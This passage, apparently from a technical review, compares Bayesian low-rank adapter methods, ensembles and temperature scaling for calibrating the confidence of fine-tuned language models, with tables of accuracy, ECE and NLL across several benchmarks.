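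The NLL was 2.47 nats, compared with 0.69 for giving both options a probability of 0.5. Nearly all of this loss must come from the 29% of answers that were wrong, at about 8.5 nats each, which means the model typically gave the correct option a probability of about 1 in 5,000 when it was wrong.

The adapter had 4.5 million weights, far more than it needed to fit 640 answers. Once the model gets every training answer right, widening the gap between the two scores still lowers the training loss. With a gap of z the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which drops from 0.0067 at z = 5 to 0.00005 at z = 10. The drop is tiny, but little in ordinary training stops the gap from widening. On a new question that the model gets wrong, the same change raises the loss from about 5 nats to about 10.

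Many settings of the adapter weights fit the 640 answers about equally well, so averaging their predictions should lower confidence on new questions where they disagree.

### Why the posterior is affordable

A rank-8 LoRA adapter for a frozen 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W₀ consists of two smaller matrices, B and A, which together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. Samplawski and colleagues adapted the output matrix and two matrices in each attention layer of Llama-2-7B, so they trained less than 0.1% as many weights as the full model has. Storing a standard deviation for each trained weight would take only 18 megabytes at four bytes each.

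A posterior over adapters saves storage, but each draw still needs its own pass through the network. The posterior also treats the frozen weights as certain. If the model learned something false in pretraining, every draw shares the error, and disagreement between draws reflects only the uncertainty that remains after fine-tuning on the data.

### Fitting a Gaussian after training

Laplace-LoRA, the first successful method of this kind according to Samplawski and colleagues, starts from an ordinary trained adapter θ* and approximates the log posterior around it by a parabola:

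log p(θ | D) ≈ log p(θ* | D) − ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

H contains the second derivatives of the negative log posterior. The right side describes a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹, which is narrow in directions where the fit worsens quickly. For 4.5 million weights, H would have 20 trillion entries. Laplace-LoRA therefore approximates each layer's block of H by a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. It then compresses the two matrices further.

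To make a prediction, the program backpropagates through the network to find how each answer's score depends on the adapter weights. A score that depends strongly on poorly determined weights gets a large variance, which flattens the probabilities. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method took 1.12 times as long to train as ordinary LoRA and 4.36 times as long to make predictions. Samplawski and colleagues ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU when they applied it to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

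Results for the Laplace approximation vary greatly between studies. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Lin and colleagues report an ECE of 3.4% for Llama-2-7B, while Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, report 5.4%. Samplawski and colleagues list 33.3%, a figure they took from an earlier paper. The error rate in that case was 19.9%, and overconfidence cannot contribute more than the error rate to the ECE. The model must therefore have been badly underconfident on many questions, which suggests that the fitted Gaussian was much too wide.

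### Learning the spread during training

BLoB (Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation) applies Bayes by Backprop to the matrix A and keeps B as a point estimate:

W = W₀ + B(μ + σε)

The change to the weights is still Gaussian when B is fixed, but it would not be if both A and B were random, because a product of two Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. BLoB adds a standard deviation for each entry of A, which comes to 2.13 million extra parameters for Llama-2-7B. Lin and colleagues measured its training time at 1.11 times that of ordinary LoRA.

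ScalaBL, the method of Samplawski and colleagues, makes far fewer numbers random. An adapter of rank 8 is a sum of eight simple components, each the product of one column of B and one row of A. ScalaBL gives each component a random strength:

W = W₀ + B · diag(s) · A

The eight strengths in s have independent Gaussian distributions, so each adapted matrix needs eight means and eight standard deviations. This adds 1,040 parameters to Llama-2-7B, about 2,000 times fewer than BLoB adds. The savings in training time and memory are much smaller, because the frozen model accounts for most of both. On Qwen2.5-7B, training took 1,050 seconds instead of 1,064, and peak memory was 22.8 gigabytes instead of 23.5.

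Each matrix has only eight strengths, so correlations between them are easy to model. When Samplawski and colleagues modeled them, ECE got worse on five of six datasets, rising from 8.9% to 13.3% on small WinoGrande. As the earlier linear example showed, independent Gaussians can spread predictions more widely than the exact posterior does. Perhaps that extra spread improves an overconfident model's calibration, though nobody has tested this explanation here.

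Cong and colleagues replaced AdamW with IVON, which gives every adapter weight its own variance. The forward and backward passes took 316.3 milliseconds per step. Sampling the weights added 1.8 milliseconds and the optimiser's update added 1.0 millisecond, so the overhead was under 1%. Tuning is again the practical difficulty, since results depend on λ and the starting variance.

### IVON's mean weights against ten draws

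Cong and colleagues used IVON to fine-tune Llama-2-7B on six datasets, including OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. They made predictions with the mean weights and by averaging over ten draws of the weights.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%): AdamW, mean, ten draws | ECE (%): AdamW, mean, ten draws |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 66.5, 72.1, 72.2 | 32.8, 27.5, 21.8 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 73.5, 76.6, 76.4 | 25.3, 23.0, 21.4 |
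| ARC-Challenge | 66.7, 69.9, 66.3 | 31.4, 25.8, 10.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.9, 87.5, 85.7 | 14.5, 10.1, 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 78.9, 80.9, 80.4 | 19.1, 11.2, 3.3 |
| BoolQ | 85.8, 86.1, 85.7 | 7.6, 5.6, 2.6 |
| Average | 76.1, 78.9, 77.8 | 21.8, 17.2, 10.6 |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 2.8 points in accuracy and 4.6 points in ECE, both from using the mean weights without sampling at prediction. Averaging over ten draws reduced ECE by another 6.6 points but lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, so about three fifths of the total calibration gain came from sampling. This result falls between the two earlier comparisons, since the mean weights gave most of the calibration gain in Chen's audio model and none of it in the Llama experiment by Doyle and colleagues.

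Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on average, but by 3.6 points on ARC-Challenge, to slightly below that of ordinary training. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence on ARC-Challenge dropped from 96% with the mean weights to 77% with ten draws. The draws must have disagreed often enough to change the leading answer on some questions. On medium WinoGrande, mean confidence was still about 98% with ten draws. The draws hardly disagreed, so averaging them could neither lower accuracy nor correct much of the overconfidence. The NLL on that dataset was 2.16 nats with ten draws, worse than AdamW's 2.03 and three times the loss from giving both answers equal probability.

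Cong and colleagues suggest that ten draws may be too few and that more would restore the accuracy. That is possible, but Samplawski and colleagues found that results for BLoB and ScalaBL levelled off at about ten draws on small WinoGrande. If IVON behaves similarly, the width of its Gaussian is more likely than the number of draws to have lowered the accuracy.

Cong and colleagues adjust the posterior's width after training by multiplying every variance by a number τ between 0 and 1. At τ = 0 all draws equal the mean weights, at τ = 0.25 each standard deviation is half its learned value, and at τ = 1 the draws come from the learned posterior. As τ rose, NLL fell and the error rate rose, with a few minor exceptions, so a user can trade accuracy against calibration by changing τ. Daheim and colleagues divided the variance by 100 in their text-generation experiments, which is equivalent to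 τ = 0.01, close to the accurate but less calibrated end of the range.

If a user picks τ from results on held-out questions, the final confidence depends on those results as well as on the posterior. Any τ above zero also requires several forward passes per prediction.

Other methods in the same table were better calibrated than IVON. The Laplace approximation with Kronecker factors had an average ECE of 7.3% and an NLL of 0.65, compared with 10.6% and 1.11 for ten IVON draws. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which predicts with one set of weights averaged over the last part of training, had an NLL of 0.73. IVON's mean weights were 3.2 points more accurate than Laplace and 1.7 points more accurate than SWA. The experiment is therefore good evidence that IVON trains accurate adapters with little compute, but weaker evidence that its variances are the best available for calibration.

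### A small random matrix behind each adapter

Three methods from 2026 place the randomness elsewhere. Bayesian-LoRA, by Lin and colleagues, borrows from sparse Gaussian processes, which describe a distribution over functions through a small number of representative values. Each adapter factor gets its own small random matrix U, usually 9 × 9, and learned matrices expand it to full size:

A = T₁ · U · T₂ + small Gaussian noise

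The 81 entries of U thus affect tens of thousands of adapter weights together, so the weights are correlated, unlike in BLoB, which uses independent Gaussians. A normalising flow, a small invertible network, transforms the Gaussian over U into a more flexible distribution. The method adds 0.42 million trained parameters to LoRA's 4.48 million.

Lin and colleagues checked that the method reduces to ordinary LoRA when the noise is almost zero. On OpenBookQA, the near-noiseless version had 77.8% accuracy and 9.8% ECE, practically the same as ordinary LoRA. The full method had 81.6% accuracy and 5.7% ECE. Removing only the flow gave 79.0% and 5.8%, so the flow improved accuracy but barely changed ECE.

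### Noise that depends on the question

Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, make the noise in A proportional to the size of each weight, with a factor that depends on the input:

A = θ + √α(x) · |θ| · ε

A network with just over a million weights computes α(x), one value for each adapted layer, from the frozen language model's final hidden vector. Sampling therefore requires an extra pass through the frozen model for each question, but prediction with the mean weights does not. In an image experiment, training took 1.29 times as many operations as full fine-tuning.

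At rank 8, the program adds eight random numbers to the eight values that A produces, instead of drawing A itself. This is exactly equivalent to drawing A for one layer at one position in the text, but a Transformer applies A at every word, so the earlier objection to local reparameterisation holds here too. As in Ruffenach's models, noise computed from the input may partly reflect real ambiguity in the answer.

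BaLoRA's effect on the calibration of language models is untested. Coscia and colleagues report only accuracy for these models. They measured ECE on four image datasets, where BaLoRA changed it by at most 0.13 percentage points. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 64.7% with LoRA and 69.5% with BaLoRA. They describe this as a controlled comparison with the same initial weights, but the LoRA accuracies are identical to those they attribute to an earlier paper in another table, so the two methods may not have been trained under matched conditions.

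### Switching adapter components on and off

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, keep A and B fixed and randomly switch whole components of the adapter on or off. Their method, DALorRA, places a diagonal mask where ScalaBL has its component strengths, and learns the probability that each component stays on. This adds one number per component, or 520 for Samplawski and colleagues' arrangement of adapters on Llama-2-7B.

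A switch that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful derivative. During training, DALorRA therefore uses a smooth substitute:

z = sigmoid( (φ + ε) / T )

Here φ sets the probability, ε is random, and a low temperature T pushes z towards 0 or 1. Prediction averages over ten masks whose entries are exactly 0 or 1.

DALorRA learns the probability that each component is on, so unlike dropout with a fixed rate, it can become more certain as data accumulate. But its KL penalty is weak. If the prior probability of "on" is 0.5, fixing a component permanently on adds only 0.69 nats, whereas the penalty for a Gaussian grows without limit as σ approaches zero. Fixing all 520 components on would add 360 nats. A long training run on a small dataset could plausibly outweigh that and turn the method back into an ordinary adapter. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report better calibration without a loss of accuracy,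 and better results than dropout applied to the same components.

### The methods side by side

Llama-2-7B on ARC-Challenge is the most common test. Each row below gives the result of ordinary LoRA in the same study, followed by that of the Bayesian method:

| Method | Added numbers | Training time | Prediction | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 5.0 million | 1.12 × | gradients | 66.7 → 66.0 | 31.4 → 12.4 | 3.71 → 0.96 |
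| IVON, mean | one per adapter weight | 1.01 × | 1 pass | 66.7 → 69.9 | 31.4 → 25.8 | 3.71 → 1.97 |
| IVON, draws | one per adapter weight | 1.01 × | 10 draws | 66.7 → 66.3 | 31.4 → 10.7 | 3.71 → 1.00 |
| BLoB | 2.13 million | 1.11 × | 10 draws | 70.2 → 70.0 | 28.3 → 14.1 | 2.71 → 0.87 |
| ScalaBL | 1,040 | about 1.1 × | 10 draws | 70.2 → 68.6 | 28.3 → 9.8 | 2.71 → 0.79 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.42 million | 1.23 × | 4 draws | 64.9 → 68.9 | 26.1 → 9.2 | 1.64 → 0.77 |

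The accuracy and calibration figures come from Cong and colleagues for the first three rows, Samplawski and colleagues for the next two, and Lin and colleagues for the last. Lin and colleagues also measured most of the training times, on medium WinoGrande. The IVON time comes from Cong and colleagues, and the ScalaBL time is estimated from its speed relative to BLoB.

The baselines differ partly because the studies stopped training at different points. Cong and colleagues report results from the end of training, while Lin and colleagues use the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Stopping early by itself prevents some of the overconfidence, which would help explain why ordinary LoRA has an NLL of 1.64 in one study and 3.71 in the other.

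Every method that averages over the posterior cuts the ECE by at least half, which is far too large a drop to be chance. But the test has only about 300 questions, too few to distinguish ECEs of 9.2%, 9.8% and 10.7%. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 6.5% if its confidences were spread evenly from 25% to 100% and its 300 answers were sorted into 15 bins. Repeating the training with new random seeds does not reveal the error due to the small number of questions, because every run uses the same ones.

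### Checking the 84% claim

Lin and colleagues state that Bayesian-LoRA reduces ECE by up to 84% at about 1.2 times the training cost. The 84% is the result on small WinoGrande, where ECE fell from 30.8% to 4.9%, but the same table shows a larger reduction, 88%, on medium WinoGrande. The smallest reductions, about 40%, were on ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA. Averaged over the six datasets, ECE fell by 72%, from 18.0% to 5.0%. The Laplace approximation achieved a similar reduction, to an average of 4.8%.

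Bayesian-LoRA looks worse by NLL than by ECE on the headline dataset, small WinoGrande. Its NLL was 0.79, compared with 0.66 for Laplace and 0.63 for BLoB, and giving both answers equal probability would score 0.69. Since the method was right on 70.9% of the questions, it must still have made some very confident errors, which NLL penalizes more heavily than ECE does. It had a lower NLL than both competitors on four of the other five datasets.

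At least some of the baseline comparisons probably also involve different training settings. Lin and colleagues say that all methods shared the same settings, including label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty. But their ECE and NLL figures for plain Bayes by Backprop match, on all six datasets, the ones that Samplawski and colleagues copied from the original BLoB paper. The near-noiseless test on OpenBookQA is some evidence that label smoothing alone doesn't explain the improvement, because it should have improved that version too, and its ECE stayed at 9.8%.

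The stated overhead is correct, but it covers only training, which took 1.229 times as long as ordinary LoRA and used almost no extra memory. The calibration results use four draws from the posterior, which make each prediction take 2.79 times as long as with an ordinary adapter. After enough predictions, the extra prediction time will exceed the extra training time. The mean weights can be merged into the model and then add no delay.

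Ordinary hyperparameter tuning can affect calibration as much as the choice of method. When Lin and colleagues searched over the learning rate and weight decay, their four preferred settings for medium WinoGrande had ECEs from 3.7% to 12.3%. The worst-calibrated setting was also the most accurate, at 77.5% compared with 73.4% for the best-calibrated one.

### How many draws were enough

Samplawski and colleagues found that accuracy, ECE and NLL improved little beyond about ten draws for BLoB and ScalaBL, but only on small WinoGrande.

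Lin and colleagues compared one and two draws on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Prediction | NLL per token | ECE | ECE on the 5% most uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 1.75 | 1.48% | 1.60% |
| Bayesian-LoRA, one draw | 1.71 | 1.51% | 1.31% |
| Bayesian-LoRA, two draws | 1.66 | 1.41% | 1.26% |

One draw improved the loss but not the overall ECE. A second draw lowered the loss by another 0.05 nats. By the 1/K rule, using two draws removes half of the extra loss from using only one, so using very many draws would lower the loss by about 0.05 nats more. The paper doesn't report variation between runs for this table, and the differences in ECE are small enough that they could be due to chance.

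Coscia and colleagues predicted an electronic property of porous crystals. Increasing the number of draws from 10 to 100 hardly changed their average error, but the disagreement among draws became a better guide to which predictions were wrong.

### Larger models and unfamiliar subjects

Samplawski and colleagues repeated their experiments on two sizes of Qwen2.5, with ten draws for both Bayesian methods. These are averages over the same six datasets:

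| Model | Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Ordinary LoRA | 87.9% | 10.1% | 0.88 |
| 7 billion | BLoB | 88.0% | 3.7% | 0.29 |
| 7 billion | ScalaBL | 87.6% | 4.0% | 0.30 |
| 32 billion | Ordinary LoRA | 93.1% | 5.1% | 0.38 |
| 32 billion | BLoB | 92.6% | 4.0% | 0.25 |
| 32 billion | ScalaBL | 92.4% | 4.4% | 0.27 |

BLoB cut the ECE by 64% in the smaller model but by 23% in the larger one, where it also lowered accuracy by half a point. A model that assigns nearly 100% probability to every answer it gives has an ECE close to its error rate. The larger model makes fewer mistakes, so much of the drop in ordinary LoRA's ECE from the smaller model to the larger one could come from better answers rather than lower confidence. On OpenBookQA, both Bayesian methods had slightly worse ECE than the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model.

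The posteriors improved calibration on subjects outside the fine-tuning data, but a lot of overconfidence remained. When the 7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on OpenBookQA and tested on university chemistry, its ECE was 23.3% with ordinary LoRA, 16.9% with ScalaBL, 16.2% with BLoB and 14.3% with Laplace. On OpenBookQA itself, all three Bayesian methods had an ECE of about 2%. The chemistry test had only 100 questions, so the ranking of the three Bayesian methods is unreliable.

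Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Llama-2-7B. On law questions, ECE was 35.2% with ordinary LoRA and 16.5% with Bayesian-LoRA. On engineering questions, Laplace had the lowest ECE, at 12.8%, compared with 20.4% for Bayesian-LoRA. One would expect errors this large if the gaps in knowledge lie largely in the frozen weights, which sampling the adapter does not change.

### One protocol for several methods

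*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that trains and tests the methods with the same code. It includes Laplace, BLoB, ScalaBL and Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB). TFB adds Gaussian noise with a single overall width to a trained adapter, and searches for the largest width that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a set tolerance. The benchmark does not include IVON or the three 2026 methods, so the evidence for those still comes from their own papers.

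The researchers first asked how much the models learned from fine-tuning at all. They compared pretrained models from the Qwen3 family with the same models after ordinary fine-tuning:

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 91.2 → 91.8 | 0.95 → 0.83 |
| WinoGrande, small | 51.1 → 76.0 | 1.66 → 2.61 |
| Logic circuits | 38.7 → 84.2 | 2.01 → 0.29 |
| Medical images | 78.9 → 89.2 | 0.78 → 0.98 |
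| Matching plots to formulas | 67.3 → 96.6 | 1.92 → 0.09 |
| Mathematics with diagrams | 50.2 → 51.3 | 1.75 → 4.76 |

Fine-tuning added about two correct answers on a 300-question ARC-Challenge test. Samplawski and colleagues (2026) also found little gain on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ. They argue that on such datasets, Bayesian adaptation is mostly a compute-intensive way to recalibrate answers the model could already give before fine-tuning. On OpenBookQA, they found that simply rescaling the probabilities often did about as well as the Bayesian methods BLoB and TFB across a range of model sizes.

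For logic circuits and plots, fine-tuning greatly improved both accuracy and NLL, so a posterior had little left to correct. Fine-tuning harmed the probabilities most on the mathematics questions, where the model learned almost nothing useful but became far more confident.

The benchmark also varied the amount of training data for WinoGrande. As the training set grew, all methods converged to similar performance, as theory predicts, since more data determine the adapter more closely. When the methods share a protocol, their advantage over ordinary LoRA depends on having little data, and results on the most popular datasets overstate how much of that advantage requires a posterior.

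### What multiple-choice tests leave unknown

In most of these experiments, the answer is a single letter. Samplawski and colleagues take the model's scores for the permitted letters and rescale them to add up to one. If the model gives A a probability of 0.3, B 0.1 and all other words 0.6, its confidence in A is recorded as 75%. This makes accuracy and confidence easy to compare, but it removes the model's uncertainty about how to phrase the answer and any chance of giving an answer that is not on the list.

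A long answer has no fixed set of options and no single probability of being correct. Predictions from different draws of the adapter may match on every common word and differ only on a date or a name, so an average over all words would hide the important difference. Different wordings of the same fact may also look like disagreement, so researchers would have to compare the meanings of complete answers, as Nakkiran and colleagues did with point estimates.

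The WikiText-2 experiment measures calibration on open text one word at a time, so it doesn't test whether a whole paragraph is true. Ordinary LoRA already had an ECE of 1.48% there, a small fraction of its ECE on the multiple-choice tests, so a posterior had little room to improve it.

Lin and colleagues come closest to long answers with competition mathematics. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write out its reasoning and measured calibration over the written solution:

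| Method | NLL of the solution | ECE of the solution | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.165 | 12.2% | 49.8% |
| Laplace | 0.81 | 7.1% | 49.8% |
| BLoB, 10 draws | 1.21 | 8.4% | 47.2% |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 draws | 0.513 | 5.8% | 51.1% |

The paper's headline 76% reduction in NLL, from 2.165 to 0.513, shows that the model gave the written solutions much higher probability. About half of the final answers were still wrong, and the ECE of the solutions does not show whether the model was less confident in the wrong answers. On 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the ECE of the written solutions was 11.3% with ordinary LoRA and 5.3% with Bayesian-LoRA, and both methods got 24 answers right. To learn whether the posterior can flag a wrong solution, researchers would have to draw several adapters, have each write a solution, and check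 how often the majority answer is correct.

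## Do ensembles, rescaling or single-pass methods give the same calibration for less?

These methods often match the calibration of weight sampling with less computation, as long as new questions resemble the ones used for tuning. Temperature scaling adds one parameter to a trained model, needs no extra passes, and can correct overconfidence about as well as averaging over a posterior. An ensemble of separately trained networks needs as many passes per prediction as the same number of posterior draws, but many times as much training. Single-pass methods would take the least computation, though most of the evidence for them comes from images. The fastest methods usually don't measure how much predictions differ between weight settings.

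### Rescaling with one number

Temperature scaling applies the softmax temperature from the recurrent experiments to any trained model. It divides all the scores by the number T that gives the lowest NLL on validation examples and leaves the weights unchanged.

Suppose a model answers 200 two-option validation questions, always with 99% confidence, and gets 150 right. Its confidence should be 75%. The gap between the two options' scores is 4.60 at 99% confidence and 1.10 at 75%, so the scores should be divided by a temperature of T = 4.60 / 1.10 = 4.18. This reduces the ECE from 24% to zero and the NLL from 1.16 to 0.56 nats. The answers stay the same because dividing every score by the same positive constant preserves their order. According to *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), temperature can only flatten or sharpen the model's existing distribution.

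Suppose 100 of the questions were on familiar subjects, where the model got 95 right, and 100 were on unfamiliar ones, where it got 55 right. Temperature scaling gives every answer 75%, because every answer had the same gap. A posterior whose draws agreed on the familiar subjects and disagreed on the others could give 95% and 55%. Both sets of predictions have an ECE of zero, but the posterior's NLL would be 0.44 instead of 0.56.

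The difference grows when the mix of questions changes. If four in five new questions are on unfamiliar subjects, accuracy drops to 63%. The rescaled model's confidence stays at 75%, which gives an ECE of 12%, while the ideal posterior remains calibrated. Real posteriors fall well short of this ideal, as the adapter results on university chemistry showed.

On familiar data, the earlier experiments with recurrent models and OpenBookQA showed that rescaling often does about as well as averaging over draws.

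*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found the same weakness under changed inputs in another calibrator that has to be fitted in advance. One version had a low ECE on the kind of data used to fit it, but did worse than the model's unadjusted token probabilities when the mathematics dataset changed.

Validation labels can also mislead, because most datasets list one correct label per example even where people disagree. If 60% of readers would choose a label and the data list only that one, a model that always picks it is marked correct every time, so full confidence seems justified. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) fitted temperatures to such labels and compared the resulting probabilities with the spread of human answers. The two still differed in all nine configurations, and the gap was about thirty times larger for language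 than for images. The language models had at most 340 million weights. A posterior trained on the same single labels would probably have the same problem.

For free text, people mostly set the temperature by hand to control variety, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes, and do not fit it to data. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* tested whether any temperature could make a model's outputs match a target distribution. For ten of the twelve models, even the best temperature for each prompt, picked in hindsight, gave a worse match than both fine-tuned versions of the model.

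### Networks trained separately

A deep ensemble trains the same network M times from different random starting weights and averages the M predictions. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports that this takes M times the computation of one network for both training and prediction. Five posterior draws also need five passes, so a five-network ensemble requires extra training and storage but no extra passes. At the speeds measured for the 355-million-weight GPT-2, five AdamW runs would take 188 hours, compared with 45 hours for one IVON run.

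The members of an ensemble can land in separate groups of good weights, which a single Gaussian cannot cover, but they do not describe the spread within each group. As an approximate posterior, an ensemble is M equal spikes, one per member, and adding more spikes does not generally bring it closer to the exact posterior.

According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), varied ensemble members also seem harder to obtain in larger models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* is more encouraging. It divides epistemic uncertainty into a visible part, which shows up as disagreement among members, and an invisible part, which the members share. As models scale up, the two parts shrink at different rates, and ensembles capture a growing fraction of the total. Both findings can hold, because members can disagree less while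 their disagreement accounts for more of the remaining error.

### Several adapters on one model

Few users can keep five copies of a large model in memory. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, trained five adapters for a single frozen copy of LLaMA-13B. The model takes up 25 gigabytes and each adapter 30 megabytes, so the five adapters together add 0.6% to storage. Each adapter still needs its own training run and its own forward pass for each prediction.

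The table also gives results for a lighter alternative, an ensemble that fine-tunes only the last layer. MMLU is a collection of exam questions.

| Dataset | Training questions | Adapters: accuracy, ECE, NLL | Last layer: accuracy, ECE, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 83%, 6%, 0.58 | 52%, 6%, 1.25 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 85%, 7%, 0.58 | 48%, 12%, 1.27 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,249 | 86%, 9%, 0.92 | 72%, 6%, 0.79 |
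| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 69%, 19%, 1.46 | 48%, 15%, 1.30 |
| MMLU social sciences | 397 | 60%, 28%, 2.72 | 46%, 19%, 1.47 |
| MMLU science and mathematics | 411 | 41%, 40%, 4.04 | 32%, 25%, 1.72 |

The adapter ensembles usually beat single adapters on accuracy and calibration, but they could not correct overconfidence that all five adapters shared. On the science and mathematics questions, the ensemble's NLL was 4.04, far worse than the 1.39 from giving all four options equal probability. The last-layer ensembles had lower ECE on four of the six datasets but learned the tasks much less well.

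Wang and colleagues prevented the explosion in NLL by applying weight decay to the matrix B at 10,000 to 100,000 times the usual strength. This tended to lower accuracy, but combining it with an ensemble consistently gave the best NLL. Results kept improving as they added adapters, up to 20, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

*Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) repeated the idea with five adapters for Mistral-7B. The ensemble overfitted much less than single adapters on CommonsenseQA but made no significant difference on the two MMLU subsets. The paper attributes this to the small training sets, on which the adapters overfit before they learn anything general.

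It also used mutual information to measure how much the adapters disagreed. Adapters fine-tuned on science and mathematics disagreed more about new questions from those subjects than about questions on social science or everyday knowledge. If disagreement measured distance from the fine-tuning data, it would have been lower on the science and mathematics questions. The frozen model had probably learned much more about the other, easier subjects in pretraining, so disagreement tracked difficulty instead.

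*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) compared an ensemble with a Laplace posterior over adapter weights on sentence sentiment classification. The ensemble had better accuracy, NLL and Brier score and made predictions more than ten times as fast, while the posterior had a slightly lower ECE. The Laplace method backpropagates through the network for each prediction, so the speed difference would be much smaller against a posterior that only needs a few draws.

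### When the members turn out alike

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, in *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), compared a wide range of Bayesian methods on six large datasets where the test data differ from the training data in realistic ways. Ensembles clearly helped image classifiers. On the two text tasks, detecting toxic comments and predicting the star ratings of product reviews, ensembles were no more accurate than single models and almost never better calibrated.

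Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the text ensembles failed because all members start from the same pretrained weights and therefore end up in the same group of solutions. This cannot be the full explanation, because their image ensembles still improved even though their members also started from one pretrained network and differed only in the last layers. Training on the text was not unusually short either, with 84,000 updates for the comments compared with 97,000 for one of the image tasks. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, a small Transformer by current standards, so the failure may not carry over to other models.

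The adapter experiments suggest that overfitting explains why Wang and colleagues saw gains from ensembles where Seligmann and colleagues did not. Wang and colleagues trained for 20 passes over small datasets, and their gain could vanish when they stopped early or strongly penalised departures from the pretrained model's predictions. With Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, the advantage of five adapters over one also grew as the adapters overfitted. Ensembles of fine-tuned models may therefore help mainly by averaging out overfitting. Adapter posteriors also help most when models overfit.

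Posteriors did not solve the calibration problem on these text tasks. Bayes by Backprop, applied only to the last layer, was among the two most accurate methods, but it was no better calibrated than a point estimate and was clearly more overconfident on the product reviews. SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to weights collected during training, was the least confident method on both tasks. This helped on the comments, where the models were overconfident, but made SWAG underconfident on the reviews. Averaging reliably lowers confidence, but whether this improves calibration depends on how confident the model was before.

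### Comparisons at equal cost

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) used Transformers that make predictions on tabular data. With the same computation per prediction, an ordinary ensemble gave most of the attainable improvement. Sampling weights from the distribution IVON learns improved on using its mean weights by 0.2% to 2.5%, with smaller gains in larger models, and about eight samples were enough. Outside the range covered by pretraining, no number of samples helped.

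Liang, Lukens and colleagues (2025) compared ensembles with posterior sampling at equal wall-clock time in *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*. Sampling the exact posterior normally takes one long chain, but they ran many short chains in parallel. These chains are too short to reach good weights unaided, so the method centres the prior on a point estimate and narrows it. A parameter s sets the prior's width, from 0, which gives only the point estimate, to 1, which gives the original posterior.

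Their text task was to tell positive from negative film reviews. "Unrelated text" covers five sets of product descriptions, product reviews and nonsense:

| Method | Epochs | Accuracy | NLL | Epistemic uncertainty, wrong answers (nats) | Epistemic uncertainty, unrelated text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 52 | 88.0% | 0.285 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 27 | 87.8% | 0.292 | 0.007 | 0.045–0.080 |
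| 10 chains, s = 0.1 | 26 | 88.9% | 0.273 | 0.013 | 0.027–0.051 |
| 10 chains, s = 0.35 | 26 | 88.8% | 0.275 | 0.035 | 0.054–0.084 |

The chains were slightly more accurate and had lower NLL than the ensemble. However, the 26 epochs don't include training the point estimate that the chains need before they can start. The comparison is fair for someone who already has a trained model.

Liang and colleagues conclude that ensembles systematically underestimate epistemic uncertainty. That holds for the wrong answers in the table, but on unrelated text the ensemble's uncertainty was higher than that of the chains with s = 0.1 and lower than that of the chains with s = 0.35. The chains' uncertainty therefore depends on the width s, which the user chooses. The experiment also provides little evidence about posteriors over language models, because the classifier had only 1,538 weights and was built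 on a frozen sentence encoder.

Short chains performed poorly without the point estimate. On a small set of handwritten digits, sampling the original posterior for 160 epochs gave 78% accuracy, compared with 92% for an ensemble. Sampling for 20,000 epochs gave 94%.

### Would the exact posterior be better?

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slow reference method, treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape where probable settings are valleys. For each draw, it gives the particle a random push and follows its path in many small steps, using gradients from the full training set. It then accepts or rejects the endpoint to correct for numerical error. With enough time, the accepted positions are draws from the exact posterior.

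In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 specialised processors to sample the weights of neural networks, including a film-review classifier that combined a recurrent network (an LSTM) with convolutional layers. For this classifier, each draw took 24,836 gradient steps, and each step required a full pass through the training data. They ran three chains of 450 draws, which took about 34 million passes in total, and discarded the first 50 draws of each chain.

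The result had higher accuracy and a better log-likelihood than deep ensembles, but about the same ECE. A perfect approximation might therefore improve predictions more than it improves calibration. The experiment used a small network that assigned one label to each review, and a similarly compute-intensive method is impractical for a model with billions of weights.

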